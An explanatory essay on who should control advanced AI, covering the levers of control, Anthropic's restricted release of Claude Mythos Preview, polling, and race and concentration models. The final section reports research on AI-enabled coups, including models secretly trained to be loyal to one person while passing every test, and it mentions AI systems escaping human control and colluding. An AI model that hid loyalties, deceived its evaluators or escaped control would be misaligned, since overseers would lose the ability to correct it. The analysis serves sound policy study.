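# Who should control advanced AI: the case for governed development and the institutions proposed for it

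## What are the levers of advanced AI, and who holds them now?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most people use these models as chatbots, or as agents that carry out long computer tasks on their own, and know them by product names such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Private firms lead the field. The American private sector invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nuclear physics, spaceflight and the internet, by contrast, were developed with public money. The argument over who should control advanced AI therefore starts with companies already making most of the decisions and other parties wanting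 a say.

"Control" is a loose word, so it helps to break it into levers, meaning decisions or resources that change what AI companies build, what their models do, who may use them or who gains. Seven levers matter here, and each applies to a model at some point between the data centre and the customer.

### From the data centre to the customer

The first lever is chips and the computing capacity ("compute") they provide. Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips running for months, which few organisations can afford. The developer often owns none of this compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so an owner that can refuse or delay capacity has some control over this lever.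 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both estimates have wide ranges.

Training adjusts an enormous list of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. The weights are the finished product. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model, so developers guard them against theft. Some developers instead publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

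A second round of training shapes what the model helps with, what it refuses and whose instructions it puts first. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a written document it calls the model's constitution. Users rarely see this lever, yet some critics consider it the main one. The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy, in Geyiktepe's account of a talk at Harvard, argues that public debate focuses too much on whether AI will fail at its objective and too little on who chose the objective. In practice, Kasy says, the people who control data, compute, expertise and energy choose it.

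Company staff then test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, sometimes with outside testers. Based on the results, the company decides when to release the model, who gets access, and which uses to permit. Access could go to the whole public, vetted customers, or nobody, and the permitted uses are written into a usage policy or a contract. Permitted uses became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for fully autonomous lethal strikes or domestic mass surveillance. Profits are the seventh lever, since whoever receives them can pay for the next model.

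### Owning, deciding and checking

People in this debate often confuse ownership, control and oversight of a company. Ownership is the right to the profits and assets, control is the power to decide, and oversight is the power to inspect whoever decides and correct mistakes. One person may have all three in a corner shop, but Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, has deliberately separated them.

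Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, and neither stake carries votes. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares together get 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The other 50.1% belongs to one special share, held by an entity that the seven co-founders run, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The founders cannot choose the whole board, because a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five independent trustees, elects and removes the majority of directors. The trust does not manage the company day to day, so its power is closer to oversight. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according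 to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

A pension fund with Anthropic shares owns part of the company, the founders and directors control it, and the trust oversees them. Amazon and Google have no votes, but they are also Anthropic's cloud suppliers, and a supplier of scarce compute can influence a company without a vote.

### Who holds what in December 2026

The table describes the United States, where most frontier development happens, and its companies. Segal writes that in China there is little question the Communist Party is in command, even where the firms' interests differ from the state's.

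| Lever | Who mainly decides | Who else has a hold on it | What changes if the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Chip makers and the large cloud companies | AI companies, through long rental contracts; investors, who finance the building; governments, through export controls | Users must find their own computers |
| Weights | The AI company | Governments, through security and export rules | Anyone can keep a copy |
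| Rules the model is trained to follow | The AI company | Large customers and governments, by bargaining or by law | Users can retrain the model to follow other rules |
| Release timing | The AI company | The US government, through voluntary testing and through pressure | The developer gets one decision and cannot reverse it |
| Access | The AI company | Governments, by order or objection; cloud companies that resell the model | Nobody can withdraw it |
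| Permitted uses | The AI company, by policy and contract | Governments, as lawmakers and as customers | Users decide, within the law |
| Profits | Founders, staff and outside investors, according to their shares | Chip and cloud suppliers, through prices and rent; governments, through tax | Users and hosting firms keep more of the gain |

AI companies come first in five of the table's seven rows. Investors have little direct say over a model once it exists, but they can decline to fund its successor. Users of open-weight models have a great deal of control over those models, and how much that control matters depends on how far the models trail the best closed ones.

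The government's levers are the hardest to identify because they kept changing during 2026. KIRO 7 reported that an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later the administration barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, then lifted the restriction within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the restriction as part of a shift towards ad hoc control.

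### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Companies had normally sold their best models to anyone who would pay, so the access lever drew little attention until April 2026, when Anthropic declined to sell its best model that way.

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It was the company's first review of this kind. In tests, the model found and exploited "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers, mostly without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it remotely by connecting to it.

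On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that defenders needed a head start because attackers could use the same skill to find flaws, and other developers would soon have similar models. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and required partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

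Anthropic itself decided to withhold the model, and its own rules did not require it to. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company had judged such risks from the model to be low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from this policy. A different management could have read the same test results, complied with the same policy and put the model on sale.

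Anthropic did consult the government about its Mythos model, but unevenly. Government organisations were among the outside testers. Anthropic also briefed the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to a company official cited in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks after the launch CISA still had no access to the model, while the National Security Agency was using it and a Commerce Department centre was reportedly testing it. At the end of April the White House opposed a plan to widen access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that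 officials had security concerns and also doubted that Anthropic had enough compute.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed weeks of close collaboration with partners and the US government. By then the government had something like an informal say over which organisations could join, though no statute gave it one.

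Anyone left off the list had nowhere to appeal. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, and Anthropic promised a similar route for security professionals, but Anthropic itself would decide whether to approve the applications. The Treasury Department also had to ask for access, and the European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it. UN Today summed up the complaint that a private company had made the choice with no government mandate, international oversight or national accountability. In The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks, and he wanted governments or third parties to be able to review the technology.

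Not all the critics think Anthropic chose badly. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic warned big companies about Mythos* objects that nobody involved in the decision was weighing the risks on the public's behalf, but concedes that more than one rival would probably have just released the model. Anthropic still runs the procedure, but has since made it more formal. In October 2026 it moved the Glasswing members into a programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

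### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic believed?

A company that announces its product is too powerful to sell invites some suspicion, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered the public evidence. It distinguishes discovering a flaw from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The company had treated these two skills as one in its announcement.

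The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Sceptics who called the two models equal were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

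It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved the discovery of flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, records of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the $100 million in credits may help explain the rise. Perhaps earlier models would have found as much if someone had paid for the same amount of searching. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla rated the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks older models were already very good at discovery, and that the new one mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

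On balance this supports holding the model back, since the jump in exploit-building would have helped attackers most. It does not show whether Anthropic picked the right fifty organisations. The review also came out two months after the decision. In April most outsiders had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account and a few early tests.

### Five tests for anyone who wants a lever

The Mythos case is a fair example of what any holder of these levers will face, and it suggests five tests for each candidate: competence, accountability, speed, resistance to abuse, and fair sharing of gains.

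Competence means understanding the models well enough to make decisions about them. Segal writes that the leading labs understand their technology better than the regulators do, and CISA, the natural agency to deal with Mythos, had lost money and staff over the previous year. But even the labs don't fully understand their models. Anthropic admitted in its system card that it found oversights late in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

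A decision is accountable if the people it affects can learn the reasons for it, contest it and, if need be, remove whoever made it. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* that a democratic state has a legitimacy here that a company cannot have, because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them. Glasswing did poorly on accountability, whether or not the choice itself was right.

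It did much better on speed. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. By April, President Trump's nominee to run CISA had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. If an institution needs two years to reach a sound decision about a model, most of the models it rules on will be obsolete by the time it decides.

Resistance to abuse concerns what happens when malicious people gain control of the lever, or when well-meaning people who hold it come under pressure. The concern applies to both labs and governments. Segal warns that labs with far more capable systems could launch cyberattacks or wield political influence on their own behalf, and UN Today reports the fear that government control could become a state monopoly and invite tyranny.

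Sharing the gains of advanced AI fairly means sharing access to the models as well as money. Glasswing's first named partners were mostly large American technology companies, and few were firms that protect critical infrastructure. Power, water and healthcare organisations joined two months later, in the June expansion.

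## Why do many people say AI will be a blessing only if it is governed?

Most people who want AI to be governed expect it to do a great deal of good. They want companies to keep developing it, under rules and institutions that can slow a release, redirect the work or halt it. This moderate position has three premises: the benefits of advanced AI are very large, people can govern the serious harms, and institutions can act in time.

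Each premise has its own opponents. People who think nobody could control the most capable systems have reason to want a ban, while those who expect governments to act clumsily or abuse their powers have reason to leave AI to the market.

### How large are the benefits?

The boldest forecasts come from people who build the technology. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, was probably only a few years away. He predicted that it would have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, with faster drug discovery, new clean energy and possibly an end to scarce resources.

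Economists have moved some way towards him. In the same month, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed the statement behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Its opening lines, quoted in KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026), say cautiously that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* lists OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic among the signatories, and Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, is on leave at Anthropic.

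These are forecasts, and the forecasters disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier work. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who signed, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. Models that finish long tasks on their own have since made that figure look low, but few of the larger forecasts include a calculation that anyone can check. Tom Cunningham, another organiser, who works at the AI research organisation METR, compares the current situation to driving in fog. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in Fortune that the signatories don't claim to have answers.

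Even if AI's total benefits are large, many people could get little. Ajay Agrawal, a third organiser, thinks AI could raise living standards broadly or severely concentrate wealth, depending on how people redesign their political and economic systems. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas of life across two surveys of Americans. Medical research was the only area where more people expected AI to do good than harm over the next ten years, by 57% to 16%. For jobs, 12% expected good and 58% expected harm.

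So the first premise is plausible as a claim about what AI could do, but weaker as a claim about what most people will get from it.

### Why doesn't private caution suffice?

People have long experience governing harms that begin with a human decision, such as selling a dangerous product or breaking into a computer. The second premise is well supported for these harms, because companies take too little care for two familiar reasons, both of which have familiar remedies.

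One reason is that competition penalises caution. Suppose two companies each have a new model ready, and each could spend three more months testing it. If only one waits, its rival takes the customers and the revenue that would pay for the next model. Both may therefore release early, even if they would prefer that both wait. A rule that binds both would remove the penalty for waiting. Hassabis, who heads one of the competing companies, describes the race as both commercial and geopolitical, and thinks progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. Other heads of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). President Trump resists a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and an American rule would indeed not bind a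 Chinese company.

The other mechanism is harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the price of the model doesn't include the hospital's losses, and the patients never agreed to the risk. Neither the developer nor its customers have much financial reason to prevent such an attack. Governments usually respond to externalities with taxes, liability or safety rules.

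Both remedies assume that a person or company is in charge of the system and will respond to a penalty. They would do little about loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Hassabis admits that controlling systems that improve themselves will need safeguards that do not yet exist. He is confident that people can solve the technical risks, but only with "time and space" that those in the field are not giving themselves. This lack of safeguards and time is the strongest reason to doubt the second premise, and the case for a ban starts from it.

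### Can institutions act in time?

The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could reverse at tolerable expense and building institutions that look for their own mistakes. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

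That advice implies that how a company releases a model matters as much as when. A company can reverse staged access, which Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview, but it can't reverse the publication of weights. The speed of AI makes the dilemma worse. Korinek points out in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give only a few years.

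The record from 2026 can support either side. The voluntary vetting scheme came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, very fast for a government. The June restriction on foreign nationals was quick too, but it forced Anthropic to disable two models, and officials soon reversed it. Institutions can evidently act quickly, but there is less evidence that they can act both quickly and well, which is probably the weakest of the three premises.

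### What do the moderates want to govern?

People who accept all three premises still disagree about what most needs governing. Hassabis thinks it is the models' dangerous capabilities. He calls his attitude "cautious optimism" and says the caution is justified because the uncertainty is great and the stakes are high. He wants an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models.

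The economists are more worried about work. They want policymakers and companies to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", according to the statement quoted in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Acemoglu and his fellow economist Simon Johnson made the historical case for this in *Power and Progress* (2023). In early industrial Britain, new machines raised output for decades while most workers' wages barely moved. Wages rose later, when unions and wider voting rights gave workers bargaining power and newer technologies created tasks for them. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that the direction of technology is a choice, and that workers need enough power to influence it. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) had already objected that pursuing machines that outperform people concentrates decisions in an engineering elite.

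Steering AI is hard because the same model can complement one worker and replace another. A program that drafts contracts may help a senior lawyer and put a junior one out of work. A regulator examining the model could not tell which would happen, since employers decide that later. Taxes on labour and capital, or rules requiring employers to consult staff, affect those decisions more directly than a test of the model would.

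Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a less urgent view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They agree that AI is transformative and improving fast, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions and, above all, to make society more resilient, so that it can better absorb attacks and errors. If they are right about the pace, the third premise is much easier to believe. Their argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can use AI without waiting for a slow-moving organisation to adopt it.

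The Vatican's position depends less on weighing harms and benefits. In *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), two Vatican departments described AI as a product of human intelligence for which people remain responsible, and expressed concern about the power of a few companies over it. Pope Leo XIV went further in his first encyclical, a letter of the highest teaching rank. According to Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers in the industrial age. The new letter appeals to the world to "disarm AI", which Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) explains as freeing AI from military and economic interests, regulating the companies more strictly, and giving communities a part in shaping it. The pope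 also considers some uses wrong in themselves. According to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, he holds that nobody may entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI, an objection that would apply even to a better-tested weapon.

### The case for banning superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, rejects the second premise. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he argues for an international ban on developing superintelligence, by which he means autonomous AI vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a country's security institutions.

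Engineers grow AI systems from data instead of programming them line by line, so even the developers do not know how the systems work. Miotti cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Capabilities are improving much faster than that understanding. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which a human must decide to use, a superintelligent agent would pursue its own objectives. Even if one scientist found a reliable method of control, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. Testing before release does little good if developers cannot control the system even inside the laboratory.

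Miotti also argues that a ban could be enforced. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The data centres are hard to hide because they use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Countries in the agreement would ban the work at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside who attempted it. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make the work too small to detect within a few years.

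The political support is broad. In autumn 2025, former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen joined AI scientists in calling for a prohibition.

Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence, but medical or scientific tools below that line could continue, which weakens the common objection that a ban would throw away the benefits of AI. The difficulty is finding the line, because inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded. For that they would need measures of computing power, tests of capability and access to the laboratories. A ban would therefore need much of the oversight that moderates want to build anyway.

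The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than Miotti suggests. He notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but in that time India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop their spread. A similar record with superintelligence might not prevent catastrophe, since on Miotti's own account a single one might be enough to cause it.

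Hassabis and Miotti still disagree about the burden of proof. Hassabis would have his standards body coordinate a slowdown if the danger proved serious enough, while Miotti would prohibit the work now because he sees no technical solution coming. Miotti's rule is better if the harm is irreversible and might come without warning, since the evidence could arrive too late. His proposal is weaker on whether the United States and China would comply while each suspected the other of cheating.

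### The case against political control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, does not dispute the first premise, but he doubts that governments would improve on the market. His *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes markets as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which technical designs, products or business models will work. Many firms try, some fail, and the survivors show everyone else what customers want. Officials who own or direct AI companies must choose which firms to support and which uses society needs without the information that competition would have given them. Thierer adds that state control of communications technology has historically endangered free speech as well as innovation.

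There are also broader arguments for leaving AI unregulated. Laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination already apply to people who use AI. Large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than start-ups can, and may in time influence the regulator to serve their interests (regulatory capture). The Collingridge dilemma is also an argument against regulating early. Legislators who act early write rules when they know least about AI's effects, and a bad rule soon becomes hard to repeal because officials, lawyers and established firms depend on it.

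This last point is a good reason for rules that expire or require regular review, but it does not show that having no rules is safer. Trial and error works well when the firm that makes the mistake bears the loss and everyone else can learn from it, but badly when strangers bear the loss, and not at all when there is no second try. Courts can order compensation afterwards only if victims can identify someone responsible who is able to pay, and a criminal who has downloaded a model will probably be hard to identify or unable to pay.

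Thierer would accept broad-based taxes and generally applicable rules. He mainly objects to government ownership and central direction, and his argument against those is strong. It is weaker against a rule that every developer must test its most capable models before selling them, because such a rule does not determine which firm or design succeeds.

### What does the public want?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. YouGov (2026) and the Annenberg researchers asked about this directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a question about the pace of development from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers confidence in the people who would make the decisions.

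| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | What the pollster asked | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Overall, how regulated should AI be? | Much more, 48%; somewhat more, 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June to 19 July | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little, 68%; about right, 22%; too much, 8% |
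| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slowly, 8% |
| Pew Research Center, 17 to 23 February | 5,119 adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | Little or none, 67% |
| Pew Research Center, same survey | 5,119 adults | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | Little or none, 59% |

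Support for more regulation crosses party lines. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, as did 63% of heavy AI users. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competition with China. However, none of the regulation questions mentioned what people might give up for more regulation, which makes it easier to support.

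Some of the public shares Miotti's fear. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems (73%) or that it would eliminate many jobs (65%).

How much voters care is harder to establish. In the midterm elections of November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% a "major" factor. Seventy-six per cent would oppose a new data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters,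 though not the most important one. But AI came last, at 1%, on the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's list of what drove people's votes, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. The exit pollsters asked voters to rate data centres as an issue, and a voter can rate several issues as major. Buchanan seems to have asked what mattered most, so voters had to weigh AI against the cost of living.

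Opposition to a data centre is also a poor measure of opinion about frontier models. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 poll that asked 1,000 adults for reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came first, with 28%. Another 15% mentioned their quality of life, 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% mentioned their utility bills. The ballot measures gave voters a say over land and water near their homes, which many of them wanted, but not over what a model may do.

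People can want rules for AI without trusting those who would write them. The Pew figures show more doubt about the government than about the companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found less trust in the government. The share of people who trust an institution to use AI responsibly, minus the share who distrust it, was minus 28 for the federal government and minus 14 for AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

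Some of this distrust depends on who holds office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The question in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) was about regulating AI "effectively", so people who strongly want rules but expect poor ones would be counted as lacking confidence.

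Americans agree even less about who should be in charge. When the Annenberg researchers asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, but a third weren't sure. Fox News pollsters gave voters a longer list in December 2025, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

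## Is advanced AI safer in few hands or in many?

Whether companies, governments or the public should control advanced AI depends partly on how many holders it should have. A holder is anyone who can run a frontier model as they please, change the rules it follows or build a better one.

Advanced AI is easier to secure in few hands, because every copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. Few holders can also slow down together more easily, since an agreement is easier to reach among three companies than among thirty. But one of them may use the technology to take power over everyone else. When there are many holders, each faces others who can resist, expose or compete with it, but a mistake or an attack by any one of them may be enough to cause a disaster. People therefore tend to prefer few holders if they mainly fear accidents and terrorists, and many if they mainly fear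 tyrants.

### Why a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of n teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

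A team can win by being more skilled or by taking fewer precautions, and μ determines which matters more. When μ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

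In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount:

- Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by the same tiny amount, which matters only if the team wins. The chance of that is 1/n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If μ/(e × n) is greater than 1, teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n).

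The 1/n explains why extra teams make the race more dangerous. In a field of five, a team expects to win only one time in five, so it rarely suffers from its own recklessness, but it gains as much from cutting corners as it would against a single rival. Hostility raises the risk because a team that hates losing will gamble more to avoid it. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

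| Number of teams | Moderate hostility (e = 0.5) | Full hostility (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |

These figures show only the direction of the effect, not the real level of danger. That direction can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then take care, and weak ones take risks. A weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field, so adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. At μ = 1, it rises from 56% to 72%.

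If every team knows the others' capabilities, the further the leader is ahead of the second team, the more precautions it can take without being overtaken. Extra teams always raise the risk in this version, because they tend to narrow the lead. The frontier companies of 2026 are probably closest to this situation, since outsiders score their models on the same public tests soon after release.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each also knows the other's. This is a reason not to have companies publish what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement. They suggest merging teams, sharing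 discoveries and agreeing on common aims, which would reduce both the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e). A single state-run project would merge all the teams into one.

The model is good evidence that rivalry erodes precautions, but it doesn't establish that AI is safer in few hands. It counts any AI that works as a success, whatever the winner does with it, even ruling everyone else. It also covers only a single race, whereas real companies release one AI system after another, and customers, courts or regulators can punish a careless company between releases.

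### How much risk does each extra holder add?

Even if holders of advanced AI are not racing, the risk grows with the number of holders. Suppose each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (0.99)^n, which is about 3% for three holders and 18% for twenty. Over ten years, it is about 26% for three and 87% for twenty.

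Nobody knows the true yearly figure, and 1% is only a convenient number. The formula also leaves out several things that could change the answer.

Counting only the holders who might attack ignores defence by the others. If nineteen others can spot an attack, block it or repair the damage, fewer attempts end in catastrophe. If each holder poses the same risk, defenders would have to prevent about 85% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen for twenty holders to be as safe as three. That may be possible in cybersecurity, where the same skill finds flaws and helps to fix them. Biology looks much worse. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's Amodei, warns that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders and could cause a worse catastrophe. So it could be reasonable to let many people have a model that is good at hacking but very few have one that can help design a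 pathogen.

The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose each of twenty small holders could cause a loss of 1 unit, while a sole holder with far greater power could cause a loss of 100. A catastrophe would be about eighteen times as likely with the twenty holders, but the average yearly loss would be 0.2 units with them and 1 unit with the sole holder. If people could never recover from the larger loss, these averages would understate the danger of a sole holder.

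A sole holder could also deliberately abuse its position, which rivals might prevent. If each holder has the same 1% chance of an accident, and rivals would prevent any abuse, three holders are safer than one when the sole holder's yearly chance of abusing its position is above about 2%. Even twenty holders are safer than one when that chance is above about 17%. Much of the argument for spreading control depends on whether abuse is that likely.

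Finally, AI companies use similar training methods and chips, so one undiscovered fault could affect them all. An extra holder then adds less risk of its own but is also less useful as a defender. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) gives an extreme example in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries both escape human control and cooperate against both governments, despite having different goals.

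### How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025. The paper starts from the fact that leaders need other people's help to take power. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to run the ministries and engineers have to keep the electricity running. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails, and this has protected many countries that had bad leaders.

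A president or general could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader would no longer have to persuade anyone. Amodei makes the same point about an army of autonomous drones, which could carry out unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to question.

The head of an AI company could gain the same power without holding public office. They could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them and to behave well in every test. If the army bought the model and installed it in its robots, the loyalty would stay hidden until the head gave an instruction. Once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, they could also pass the hidden loyalty on to later models.

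Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few insiders could have exclusive access to systems that surpass people at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and planning. The insiders could use these systems to gain influence quietly, well before anyone saw a reason to resist.

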